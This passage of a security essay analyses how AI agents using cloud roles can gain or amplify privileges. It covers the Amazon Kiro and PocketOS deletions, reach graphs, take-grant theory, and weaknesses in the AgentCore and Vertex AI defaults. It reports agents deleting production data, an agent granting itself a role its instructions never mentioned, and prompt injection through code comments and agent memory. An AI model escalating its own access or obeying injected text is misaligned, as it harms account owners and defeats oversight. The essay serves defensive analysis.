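Amazon says a misconfigured role made the outage possible, and nothing in the newspaper's account contradicts this. If the role had not permitted the deletion, the cloud would have refused it. Amazon also says any tool could have caused the same outage. That is true, since an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but it does not show that an engineer would have been as likely to do so.

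AWS's security guidance treats agents as a special case because an agent uses a developer's broad permissions at machine speed, without the human judgment that made those permissions acceptable. In one of AWS's hypothetical examples, an agent looking for ways to reduce storage costs mistakes frequently used production data for unused data and deletes it.

If the guidance is right, whether a role is misconfigured depends partly on who or what will use it. A role that lets a senior engineer delete any environment may be acceptable for the engineer but too broad for a coding agent. AI may therefore be part of the cause even when an incident is attributed to a "misconfigured role", because the mistake may have been letting an agent use permissions meant for a person.

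The guidance also partly supports Amazon's position, because both make access control the customer's main protection. If the engineer's permissions were broader than AWS had intended for any employee, the role was misconfigured whether or not Kiro used it. The public accounts do not list the actions the role should have excluded.

Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which The Decoder argues is hard to reconcile with blaming user error alone. But peer review can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so it fits either explanation. A rule in Amazon's retail business is more informative because it applies specifically to AI-assisted changes. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports on a briefing note for retail technology staff, under which junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to approve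 any such change. Amazon's retail managers evidently thought that these changes needed extra checking, at least when less experienced staff made them.

Speed and judgment are separate parts of the argument. Judgment affects how often an agent chooses a harmful action, while speed affects how many actions it takes before anyone can step in. Their combined effect is a simple product:

Expected harmful actions = actions taken × share of actions that are harmful

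Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer makes 100 changes a week and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The engineer then causes about one harmful change every ten weeks. An agent that makes 10,000 changes a week, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, causes about one every week. The agent causes ten times as many harmful changes, despite being ten times as reliable per change, because it makes 100 times as many changes. Better models therefore reduce the danger only if their error rate falls faster than their number of actions rises.

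The PocketOS deletion, however, took a single request, which a person could have sent just as quickly, so speed explains little about it. It matters more that a person might have stopped to check which environment the volume served. Drawing on Railway's experience, Abdelwahab similarly argues that someone who types a command knows why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that people know production and staging differ even when an API treats them alike, and that people tend to stop and ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent often keeps going and may make things worse.

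These are a vendor's observations, not measurements. People delete production databases too, and there is no count for either incident of how many similar tasks agents completed safely. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had not seen evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but its rebuttal contains no error rates for people or agents. A fair comparison would need the number of harmful actions per task for both, on similar work and with similar permissions. Without those numbers, AWS's advice is a sensible precaution, but the claim that agents make worse decisions than engineers is unproven.

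### When an agent uses its user's own role

An agent that runs on an engineer's own role normally gives the engineer no additional privileges, because the role allows the same actions with or without the agent. If the agent accidentally deletes something, that may still be a serious failure, but it is not privilege amplification.

The same reasoning applies to Crane. The token covered Crane's own Railway account, so the agent did not give Crane any power that Crane lacked. But a contractor might be allowed to instruct the agent without being able to log in to Railway or open the file containing the token. If the agent used the token for that contractor, the contractor would gain all the access the token permits. A colleague who could open the file would gain no access from the agent, because they could already use the token themselves.

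An agent can amplify an engineer's privileges even when the same role policy applies to both, if it lets the engineer skip an approval that the policy does not contain. For example, an engineer who needs a colleague's consent to delete an environment by hand, but can have an agent delete it without asking anyone, gains the power to delete it alone. According to the Financial Times, the engineers in the Kiro case did not need the second approval that AWS would normally have required, but its account does not make clear whether they could also have skipped it when working by hand. If they could not, Kiro amplified their privileges; otherwise, it gave them no additional power.

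An agent can also help people do things they are allowed to do but don't know how to do. Abdelwahab notes that many people now use Railway through agents, and that their experience varies far more than Railway originally planned for. Someone who has never managed a database may have permission to delete one. An agent makes that permission easier to use, perhaps by accident, but this does not count as amplification here because the comparison is between permissions, not skills.

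Outsiders can still exploit an agent that runs under its user's own role, through prompt injection or a compromised MCP server. In the MCP attack that AWS describes, the attacker alters a software component the server depends on, and the altered code uses the agent's credentials to read sensitive files and copy them to a location the attacker controls. The server's own code sends the requests, so the attacker does not need to manipulate the model's behavior.

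## How permission to change infrastructure leads to further permissions

An agent's reach is everything it can obtain through a chain of permitted steps, which is often far more than the permissions listed in its policy. For example, the shared agent can update 12 functions, but its policy lists none of the permissions that come with those functions' roles.

Each step in such a chain is a request that some policy allows, so the cloud behaves correctly throughout. *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) presents a public catalog of AWS permissions that can be used in this way to gain further permissions, sometimes including control of the whole account. *Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy, and spectacular vulnerability disclosure write-ups* (Art and Maher, 2026) reports 65 documented permission sets.

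### An account as a graph

One way to calculate reach is to draw the account as a graph, with a point for each principal and an arrow, or edge, from A to B if A can obtain B's permissions. Three kinds of edge matter most here.

| Edge from A to B | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can take on | A may assume role B, or issue itself credentials for user B | A developer assumes a deployment role |
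| Can assign | A may attach role B to a program that A controls, or add B's permissions to A's own policy | An agent starts a server that runs with a database administrator's role |
| Can change the code that runs as | A may edit a program that runs with B's permissions | An agent updates a function that has its own role |

A principal that can edit any policy can give itself any permission that another principal in the account has, so it has a "can assign" edge to every other principal.

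A single policy rarely shows whether an edge exists. A role's trust policy may exclude a principal whose own policy allows it to assume the role, and a permission ceiling may block a step that both policies allow. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) describes a commercial tool that evaluates all these policies together before drawing an edge. Some steps also require two permissions. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, a report for the security company Sysdig, Brucato and Clark (2026) point out that giving a function a more powerful role requires permission both to change the function's settings and to hand over the role.

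Once the edges are known, the calculation is a repeated expansion:

Reached(0) = {the agent's role}

Reached(n + 1) = Reached(n) ∪ {B : some A in Reached(n) has an edge to B}

Each round adds every principal that is one edge away from those already reached. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing, and the agent's reach is then everything the reached principals may do. Every round except the last adds at least one principal, so an account with 200 principals needs at most 200 rounds.

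### The shared agent's reach

Suppose the 12 functions run under 5 roles. Four of the roles are for ordinary work, such as writing to a database, and together they allow 30 actions that the agent's own role does not. The fifth is used by only one function, which sets up accounts for new staff, and it allows changes to the cloud account's permissions. Suppose also that the cloud account allows 5,000 actions in total and has no permission ceilings.

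| Round | What the agent gains | Actions in reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Its own role: 40 reads and 12 updates | 52 |
| 1 | The five function roles: 30 ordinary actions and permission editing | 83 |
| 2 | Everything else, because it can now edit permissions | 5,000 |

The agent gains access to the whole account in two rounds. A function that the agent has rewritten sends requests under its own role, with no label showing that an agent caused them.

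To recompute a requester's gain, the expansion has to run twice, once from the agent and once from the requester's own permissions.

| Requester | Direct gain | Full gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst who can read 2 buckets | 50 | 4,998 |
| Colleague who can read all 40 buckets but update no functions | 12 | 4,960 |
| Engineer with the same permissions as the agent | None | None |
| Outsider whose text the agent obeys | 52 | 5,000 |

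The engineer gains nothing, but only because the engineer could already take over the account without the agent.

Almost all of the analyst's full gain comes from the agent's permission to update the staff-account function. If the administrator removes that permission, and the other four roles lead no further, the agent's reach falls to 81 actions and the analyst's gain to 79. Removing the other 11 update permissions instead would leave the gain at 4,998. The number of permissions in a policy is therefore a poor measure of the danger, and an administrator who removes permissions without looking at the graph may remove the wrong ones.

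### Whether reach can always be computed

The expansion works on a fixed graph, but an agent that can create users, roles and functions changes the graph, and each new principal can add edges. Computer scientists studied a general form of this problem in the 1970s for multi-user operating systems.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object, such as "read" or "own". Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then performs a fixed series of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. The table is safe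 for a right if no series of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it.

Read literally, this would make almost every useful system unsafe, since owners are supposed to be able to share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first deleting from the table any subjects trusted not to pass the right on. Similarly, a human administrator of a cloud account could always give the agent more permissions, but the agent's reach includes only what it can obtain without the administrator's help.

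They prove that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each cell of the tape is a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell.
- The symbol in a cell is a right that the cell's subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state is also a right, held by the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
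- Each instruction in the machine's program becomes one or two commands that check these rights and replace them. If the machine moves past the last cell used so far, the command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the Turing machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A method for deciding safety would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible.

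The result rules out a single method that can decide safety for every system. Harrison and colleagues also construct one particular system whose safety no method can decide, but safety remains decidable for many others. If commands cannot create anything, safety is decidable, though the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the worst cases take exponential time. Safety is also decidable if each command performs only one operation. That restriction is unrealistic because such a system could not create a file and record its owner in the same command. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in its analysis of how hard this restricted case is.

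Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, took a different approach, fixing a small set of rules and asking what could happen under those alone. Their take-grant model represents a system as a graph whose edges carry rights, including two special ones called "take" and "grant". Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules:

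- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over z.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights that it has.

In a graph that contains only subjects, p can obtain a right over q exactly when some subject s already has that right and a path of take and grant edges connects p to s. The edges may point in either direction, and Snyder's example shows why. In it, a has the grant right over c, and c has a right over b that a wants. The grant right only lets a give rights to c. But a can create a new object, d, and give c the right to grant rights to it. If c then grants d its right over b, a can take that right from d.

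Deciding who can obtain what then means searching the graph for a path, which takes time proportional to the number of points and edges. New subjects and objects do no harm, because they cannot connect parts of the graph that were previously unconnected.

Cloud permissions resemble the take-grant model. Assuming a role, or rewriting code that runs under one, works much like taking, and attaching a policy to another principal works like granting. The largest difference is that Snyder's example requires c to cooperate. A function runs whatever code it contains, so anyone who can rewrite that code can make it cooperate, but a human colleague might refuse. An agent that can add permissions to an engineer's account does not thereby gain the engineer's permissions.

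Snyder's analysis of theft, in which nobody who already has a right will grant it to p, is closer to an attack on a cloud account. In that case, p can obtain the right only if it can get the take right over one of the owners, much as an intruder has to take over a principal that already has the permission. The comparison is still imperfect because Snyder lets everyone else cooperate fully.

Cloud policies also contain conditions and denials, which the four rules cannot express. Under take-grant, acquiring a right never requires the absence of another. On AWS, an agent allowed to delete a policy that denies it access can gain that access without being granted a new permission. AWS also keeps adding operations, any of which may create a new kind of edge. The linear-time theorem therefore does not cover AWS. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, nevertheless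 concluded that an extended version of the model could find security flaws in real systems.

In many accounts, an agent's reach is easier to calculate than the theory might suggest, because once the agent reaches a principal that can edit permissions without a ceiling, it can reach the whole account. Finding all the edges is harder. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* quotes Datadog's finding that every open-source tool it evaluated missed the same 27 of the 65 cataloged paths (42%). The blog's own comparison of five scanners found coverage ranging from 7% to 93%, although 25 of its 57 paths came from the catalog of one tool, cloud-audit. A scanner that misses an edge may report that an agent's reach is small when it is the whole account.

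### Build and deployment pipelines

Some edges do not appear in the cloud's policies. A continuous integration and continuous deployment (CI/CD) pipeline tests each change to a program and installs it on live servers. It needs broad permissions to do this, and it runs scripts that are often stored with the program's code. Anyone who can change those scripts and start the pipeline has a "can change the code that runs as" edge to the pipeline's role.

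In Goel's CI/CD scenario, a development agent can start pipeline runs and read the code repository, the logs and the files that each run produces. The agent works in an isolated container, but the runs it starts have production credentials, network access and permission to deploy software and change persistent infrastructure. If the agent can also write the pipeline's scripts, it can do everything the pipeline can, however well the container isolates it. The logs may also provide a "can take on" edge, because the agent can read any tokens they contain.

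Goel gives the example of an agent that reviews a proposed code change, obeys hostile comments in it and starts a deployment to production without proper approval. This may leave a backdoor or a faulty configuration in place after the agent has finished. In every undefended run of Goel's experiment, the model failed to prevent leaks through pipeline scripts.

The cloud's records may not show this edge. The code-hosting site usually controls who can edit the scripts, while the cloud checks only the pipeline's role. A graph drawn from AWS policies alone would therefore show no way for the agent to take on the pipeline's powerful role. A code interpreter on an agent platform can add a similar edge if it runs under its own service identity.

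Many teams require a second person to approve a deployment. Snyder uses the term "conspiracy" for the smallest number of subjects who must act to transfer a right. Mandatory approval raises that number from one to two, so the agent can no longer follow the edge alone. This works only if every route to production requires approval, and Goel warns that an agent can sometimes avoid approval by having one workflow start another.

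### Whether AI makes a difference

A set of credentials can lead to the same access whether a person, a script or a model holds them, and attackers were exploiting such escalation paths long before AI agents existed. After building an AI attack system, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, similarly concluded that AI doesn't necessarily create new openings but speeds up the exploitation of known misconfigurations.

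A more capable agent finds more of the permissions within its reach, and finds them faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a route has five steps and an agent has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the route in about 3% of attempts (0.5⁵), while an agent with a 90% chance at each step will complete it in 59%. A modest improvement per step therefore makes a large difference on long routes. Speed can also compensate for a lack of skill, since the weaker agent would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The true figure would be lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not independent.

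The best evidence that models can find long routes comes from *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which describes a two-week exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on a staging copy of its AWS research platform. The simulated attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data researchers should not be able to read. One model found a five-step route to other users' data and running programs, using less than £150 worth of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted the flaw, and it also affected the production platform until AISI fixed it.

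The models were less reliable when they only read the source code. This method produced the most reports of serious problems, but an experienced engineer found that many were overstated or impossible to exploit, and sorting through them took more labor than any other approach. The models found the five-step route only when they could test their ideas on the live system, either autonomously or with a security researcher approving each action. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. The search was cheap, but AISI does not say how long a human expert would have needed, so it is unclear how much faster the models were.

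Unit 42's experiment, published in April 2026, gives more information about how fast such an attack can be. Its system, Zealot, consists of a supervising agent and three specialist agents. The researchers gave it one goal, to extract sensitive data from a database in a test environment on Google Cloud. The first cloud identity that Zealot captured could not read the data, and the system succeeded only after one of its agents granted itself another role, a step its instructions had not mentioned. According to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, Zealot took two to three minutes to get from initial access to the data. However, Unit 42 had planted the vulnerabilities, so Zealot was certain to have something to find. It also got stuck at times, for instance on an irrelevant network address, and needed a person to intervene.

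Skyhawk Security reported that its AI system went from a low-privilege role to control of a financial company's entire AWS organization in seconds, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Skyhawk AI Red Team seizes AWS organisation in seconds*. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* adds that a static graph of the same environment had shown no such route, and that the AI found one by changing roles along the way. Skyhawk was testing its own product on a client it did not name. If the account is accurate, the static graph probably left out edges that appear only after an earlier step has changed a role.

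Models can also find undocumented kinds of escalation path. Seth Art of Datadog used an AI-driven workflow to find 17 new ones in AWS, according to Conference Intel's *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026). A path built into AWS's permission system can exist in any account where the customer has granted the right combination of permissions.

These results depend only partly on the model. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* describes a benchmark of 257 security challenges, including multi-step cloud attacks, in which the same model's performance varied widely with the agent software around it. The capability is also not limited to the companies with the best models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested by mid-2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity tasks. An administrator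 who leaves a long route open because few people could find it may therefore have only months before downloadable models can find it too.

### The November 2025 intrusion

On 28 November 2025, an intruder took over an AWS account in much the same way as in the shared-agent example. Brucato and Clark report that the intruder found working credentials for one of the account's users in publicly readable storage. The user was not an administrator but could update functions and read settings across much of the account. One of those functions ran under an administrative role, and the intruder used that function to obtain an administrator's keys within eight minutes of stealing the credentials.

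The user's read permissions helped the intruder see the limits of the user's access but did not extend it. Even so, the intruder's attempts to assume roles with administrative-sounding names failed, and the first user the intruder targeted was not an administrator, despite its name.

The intrusion involved 11 distinct identities, made up of five users and six roles. Brucato and Clark count 19 principals because they add 14 sessions under those roles to the five users, and some retellings describe these as 19 compromised accounts. Four of the users already existed, and the intruder created the fifth and made it an administrator. The intruder went on to copy secrets, logs and internal files, and ran language models at the victim's expense.

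The evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial but fairly strong. The intruder's code referred to a repository that does not exist, and some of the account numbers it tried were simple runs of digits. Both look like model hallucinations. One session name included the word "claude". Brucato and Clark also cite the code's style and how quickly it appeared. It is harder to tell how much time the model saved, because the method of updating a function to use its role was already well documented, and a person with a prepared script might have been just as quick.

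This was credential theft, not privilege amplification, but an agent with the same permissions could have gained the same access, and so could anyone able to direct it. Brucato and Clark recommend limiting code updates to specific functions and giving each function's role only the permissions it needs. In this account, either change could have blocked the step that led to the administrative role.

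## How one agent's access exposes other agents and the account

Companies often run several AI agents in one cloud account, so one agent's credentials can give it access to the others. Agent A exposes agent B when A's credentials allow it to access B's memory or code, or to give B a task. An agent's memory is the store of past conversations and notes that a hosting platform keeps for it.

Suppose a company has a scheduling agent and a payroll agent, and the scheduling agent's role can read the payroll agent's memory. Anyone who can direct the scheduling agent can then learn what employees have discussed with the payroll agent. The cloud checks only the scheduling agent's role, and the request does not pass through the payroll agent's model, so using a better model there would not prevent the read. If the scheduling agent instead sends the payroll agent a message asking for someone's salary,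 the payroll agent's model may refuse, and a better model gives some protection.

Some permissions also give one agent a chance to persuade another. If the scheduling agent is allowed to start the payroll agent, it can also make requests of it. If it is allowed to write to the payroll agent's memory, it can leave text there that the payroll agent later treats as an instruction.

Exposure makes the security of each agent depend on all the others. If n agents can read a memory, and an attacker has a chance p of taking over any one of them in a year, then

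Chance that the attacker can read the memory = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent has a 2% chance of being compromised (an invented figure), a memory that only its own agent can read has a 2% chance of exposure, and one that 20 agents can read has a 33% chance. This calculation assumes that attacks on different agents succeed independently. Agents that run the same software may be vulnerable to the same attack, which would bring the 33% closer to 2%.

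### The AgentCore starter toolkit

In April 2026, Unit 42 published a study of the AgentCore starter toolkit, an AWS command-line program that deploys agents on AgentCore Runtime. By default, the toolkit creates a memory store for the agent, an execution role and a repository for its container image, which packages the agent's code with the files it needs to run. Each agent got its own role, but the role's permissions covered resources throughout the account.

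| What the role covered | What an agent gained | How this helped with the other permissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All container images | Other agents' code and configuration, and the code of unrelated programs | Images can contain the identifiers of other agents' memories |
| All agents' memories | Reading and changing stored conversations | Changed memories can influence what other agents do |
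| All code interpreters | Running code under each interpreter's role | An interpreter's role may allow actions that no agent's own role allows |
| All other agents | Starting any agent with a request | An agent with few permissions can give tasks to one with more |

The first two permissions show how one permission can make another more useful. An agent can read another agent's memory only if it knows that memory's identifier, and Unit 42 describes the obscurity of these identifiers as the main barrier. But the permission to download images let the researchers use one agent's role to download another agent's image, where they found the identifier in a file. An administrator who considered each permission separately could have missed this risk, because downloading an image does not look like a way to read conversations.

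The researchers demonstrated the download and the recovery of the identifier. They described the last step, reading or altering the conversations, as something an attacker could then do. The role's policy allowed that step, so it would very likely have worked. But the scenario begins with an agent that an attacker already controls, and the researchers did not estimate how often that happens.

An agent that only formats charts could therefore have access to everything stored in the memory of the company's other agents, and so could anyone who can direct it.

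### Code interpreters with their own roles

A code interpreter is a service that runs code for an agent in an isolated environment, for example to analyze a spreadsheet. Sonrai Security, which sells cloud permission controls, reports in *AWS AgentCore* that AWS's standard interpreter comes without cloud credentials. Customers can also create custom interpreters and give them execution roles that let the code, for instance, read files from storage.

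An interpreter runs code supplied by the caller, but with the interpreter's permissions, not the caller's. Suppose an agent's role allows it to read two buckets and call an interpreter whose role can read a customer database. The agent can send the interpreter code that reads the database, even though the agent's own policy doesn't grant access to it. Permission to call the interpreter is therefore nearly the same as permission to assume its role. Sonrai Security points out that the caller doesn't have to be an agent, since people and ordinary programs can also call an interpreter directly if their policies allow it.

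In the graph from the previous section, this is a "can change the code that runs as" edge, and the interpreter's normal use creates it because the interpreter accepts new code with every call. With a cloud function, an attacker has to change the function's code before it will do something new with its role.

The role's trust policy does not show which agents or people can run code in the interpreter. AWS's sample policy for interpreters checks that the request to use the role comes from AgentCore in the customer's own account. To find out who can run code, an administrator has to search the account's other policies for permission to call the interpreter.

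Sonrai Security's tests found that network isolation only partly limited how code in an interpreter could use the interpreter's role. In public mode, the code could use all of the role's permissions. In the more restrictive sandbox mode, many calls to AWS services failed, but several storage operations still worked. AWS logged the creation of new interpreters, but it logged calls to them only if the customer turned that on. When call logging was off, an unauthorized caller could use an interpreter's role without leaving a record of the call.

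A separate role can also be a safeguard. If the interpreter's role allows less than the agent's, code that the model writes can do less damage than it could with the agent's credentials. The danger comes from interpreters whose roles allow something their callers' roles do not.

Sonrai Security also complained that AgentCore did not support resource-based policies, which customers attach to a resource to control who may use it. That is now partly out of date, because as of June 2026 AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* listed support for agents, memories and gateways (services that connect agents to tools), though not for code interpreters. A customer can therefore attach a policy to the payroll agent's memory that denies the scheduling agent access, whatever that agent's role allows. A policy that only allows the payroll agent may not keep the scheduling agent out,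 because an allow in the scheduling agent's own policy is generally enough to grant access.

### The default service identity on Vertex AI

A service identity is an account for a program rather than a person. One kind on Google Cloud is the service agent, which Google creates and manages so that one of its services can work in a customer's project (a container for cloud resources). Service agents are not AI agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that resources on its AI platform act with an identity of their own, not with the permissions of whoever created them. That identity can have read access to all the project's files in Cloud Storage and all its data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

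Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in March, examined Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's hosting platform for agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that revealed the credentials the agent ran under. These belonged to the platform's default service agent and let the researchers read every storage bucket in the customer's project.

The same credentials also gave access to some of Google's own resources. The researchers downloaded the hosting platform's core container images from repositories that ordinary customer accounts could not open. They could also list other restricted images and read deployment files in the Google-managed project where the agent ran. One of those files named a restricted internal bucket, but the credentials did not open it. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes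 "unrestricted access" to the Google project that hosts Vertex AI, which is more than the researchers found.

Another boundary protected Google Workspace, the company's office software. The agent's token had scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive that customers could not remove. But a program needs a matching permission as well as a scope to open someone's mail, and the default identity did not have one. Unit 42 calls this an effective boundary but still objects to the scopes. If an administrator later grants the permission, the scopes will not limit what the agent can do with it.

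The researchers wrote the agent's code themselves, so the study does not show that an outsider could extract credentials from a benign agent. It also does not show who would gain from the default identity, since the person who deploys an agent may already have access to the whole project.

In *Double Agent*, a study for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) describe a clearer case of privilege amplification. They found that a user with permission to update an existing agent could add code to it, and that the code ran as the default service agent. Through that identity, the user could read every chat session, the agents' memories and the files in the project's storage buckets. The update required no storage permissions in the project, so a user without them could gain access to those files.

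They also studied Ray on Vertex AI, a service for spreading computations across many machines. A user with the platform's read-only Viewer role could take full control of a cluster's main machine and, through the service agent attached to it, read and write data in storage and BigQuery. The service agent's role also included permission to issue credentials for other accounts, but the token's scopes blocked this. In the Workspace case, the scopes were broad, and the missing permission provided the protection instead.

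AWS's toolkit gave each agent a separate role, but every role also granted access to the other agents' resources. On Google's platform, agents shared one identity by default, so the cloud's permission check could not keep one agent out of another's memory.

### The providers' replies and the defaults in late 2026

Unit 42 reported its AgentCore findings to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS then added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are "designed for development and testing purposes" and that it does not recommend them for production. AWS also told the researchers that the roles have a "flat permission structure" that does not follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs.

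Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses service identities. It also advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account. According to Unit 42, Google has since changed the process for deploying agents, so the researchers' code may no longer work. Google also confirmed that the service agent cannot alter the production images, so an attacker could not use it to plant code in other customers' agents. When Shparaga and Hasson reported their findings, Google replied that the services were "working as intended" but forwarded the report to its product team.

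AWS now recommends a newer program, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. The sample execution role in AWS's current guide contains no permissions for other agents, their memories or code interpreters, but it still lets an agent download images from every repository in the account within one region. The toolkit's own guide, AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, has a similar sample and advises customers to limit it to the agent's own repository before production. These samples do not show what roles the new program creates. AWS says the permissions a deployment needs depend on what the project contains, and it gives no single policy.

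Google has renamed its platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and made a separate identity for each agent generally available. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommends this option, but in August 2026 Google Cloud still listed the shared service agent as the default identity.

| Identity on Google's platform | Which agents use it | What it can access | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
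| Default service agent | All agents in the project without another identity | Every storage bucket, chat session and memory in the project, in the researchers' tests | Default |
| Customer's own service account | Agents the customer assigns to it | Whatever the customer allows | Optional |
| Agent identity | One agent | Its own sessions, memories and code sandboxes, plus logging and model calls | Recommended, but the customer must choose it |

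The separate identity also makes a stolen token less useful. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that a certificate ties each token to the environment where the agent runs, so the token normally fails anywhere else. Code inside that environment can still use the token, so a user who can update the agent would still gain the agent's permissions. By default, those permissions would no longer include access to other agents' memories or the project's files.

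### Whether a documented default is a flaw

The cloud enforced the policies as written, so AWS and Google can reasonably say that their permission checks did not malfunction. The case for calling the defaults flawed anyway has four premises:

1. The default gives agents access they do not need.
2. The provider could offer a narrower default that still works.
3. Some customers keep the default where it can do harm.
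4. Documentation does not reliably prevent this.

If all four are true, the provider should change the default as well as describe it.

AWS has effectively accepted the first premise by saying that the toolkit's roles do not follow least privilege. Google has not. Some agents need to read files, but few need to read every file in a project. Google's separate agent identity has no access to storage buckets by default, so Google evidently thinks an agent can start work without it.

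The separate identity also supports the second premise because it is a narrower option that Google already offers. Existing agents may rely on the old default's permissions and would stop working without them, which is a good reason not to change those agents suddenly, but it does not apply to new ones. On AWS, the toolkit creates the agent's memory and image repository, so it has the information it needs to limit the role to them. It could also leave out access to interpreters and other agents until the customer asks for it.

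There is less evidence for the third premise. The studies are demonstrations, and none measures how many customers kept the default roles in production. Shparaga and Hasson cite a figure that 98% of enterprises are experimenting with or deploying AI infrastructure such as Vertex AI, but this doesn't show how many left the defaults unchanged. The researchers' employers also have a commercial interest. Palo Alto Networks uses both of Unit 42's articles to promote products that detect agents with too many permissions, and XM Cyber sells software for finding attack paths. This is a reason to be wary of phrases such as "Agent God Mode", but the underlying permissions are not in serious dispute.

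However, the premise requires only that some customers keep the default, and AWS warns in its guidance that developers often leave unused permissions in place. Labeling a role "for development" limits what people are supposed to use the agent for, but it doesn't restrict what the role can access. A test agent running in the same account as production agents could have used the toolkit's role to read their memories. AWS's defense works best for customers who keep development in a separate account with no sensitive data.

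On the fourth premise, a warning can help only customers who read it. AWS added its warning after Unit 42's report, so earlier customers deployed agents without it, and the warning does not remove permissions from existing roles. The toolkit appeals especially to people who don't want to write a policy, and they may be the least likely to study one. Even a careful reader might not notice that access to images helps an agent read memories.

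Only the customer knows what an agent is for, so the customer must choose its permissions. The providers could use this to defend a broad default, but it is a better argument for a narrow one. When an agent lacks a permission it needs, it produces an error that someone will notice and fix. An agent with too many permissions works normally, so its operator may not notice the problem until someone misuses the extra permissions.

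The argument is strongest against AWS's toolkit, because AWS itself says nobody should use the toolkit's roles in production. It also applies to Google's shared identity for new agents, now that a narrower one is available. In both cases the flaw is in the design of the default, not in the software that enforces it, so customers should not wait for a security patch and may have to replace the roles themselves.

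Customers do not control the permissions on Google's repositories, so Google cannot use documentation to make them responsible for the service agent's access to its restricted images. The service agent may need to read some of these images to start an agent, but that would not explain why it could list others. Google says the service agent cannot alter production images. That addresses the more serious danger, but not the disclosure of the images' contents.

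## Capping what an agent can hold

Customers who replace a default role have to decide what the new role should allow. The usual answer is least privilege, a principle the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes their rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and should have no access until someone grants it. The paper argues that coding agents reverse this default. An agent inherits its operator's files, credentials and network access as soon as the operator installs it, before anyone has decided what it needs.

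*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege to the tools an agent can see, the need for each call, the call's arguments, the data returned to the model, and the authority given to a sub-agent. A cloud's policies cover only part of this. They can restrict which operations an agent performs on which resources, but they cannot determine whether the current step of its task needs those operations.

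### Granting and capping

A permission ceiling is a policy that grants no access itself and only caps what other policies can grant. Suppose the shared agent's role allows it to read files in 40 buckets, and a ceiling on the role allows reading and deleting files in any bucket. The agent can read files in the 40 buckets but cannot delete any, because no policy has granted deletion. If a developer later gives the role permission to update functions, the agent still cannot update them, because the ceiling does not include functions. A ceiling therefore protects the account against mistakes in future grants.

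AWS has controls of both kinds.

| Control on AWS | What it does | Who usually sets it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy on an agent-specific role | Grants | Whoever creates the role | One agent, or several that share the role |
| Resource-based policy | Grants or denies | Whoever manages the resource | One resource |
| Session policy | Caps | The program that assumes the role | One session |
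| Permission boundary | Caps | A security team | One role or user |
| Service control policy | Caps | A central team | Every principal in an account or group of accounts |
| Resource control policy | Caps | A central team | An account's resources, whoever sends the request |

AWS advises customers to create separate roles for agents, with narrower permissions than people have for similar work. Separate roles also make permission boundaries more practical, because a boundary can then restrict the agent without restricting the developer. Developers can still run the agent under their own roles, but the service control policies would apply even then, since they cover every principal in the account.

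### The intersection rule and its exceptions

Within one AWS account, grants add up, but every ceiling has to allow an action. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes this as a union of the grants and an intersection with the ceilings. For a role, the rule is roughly:

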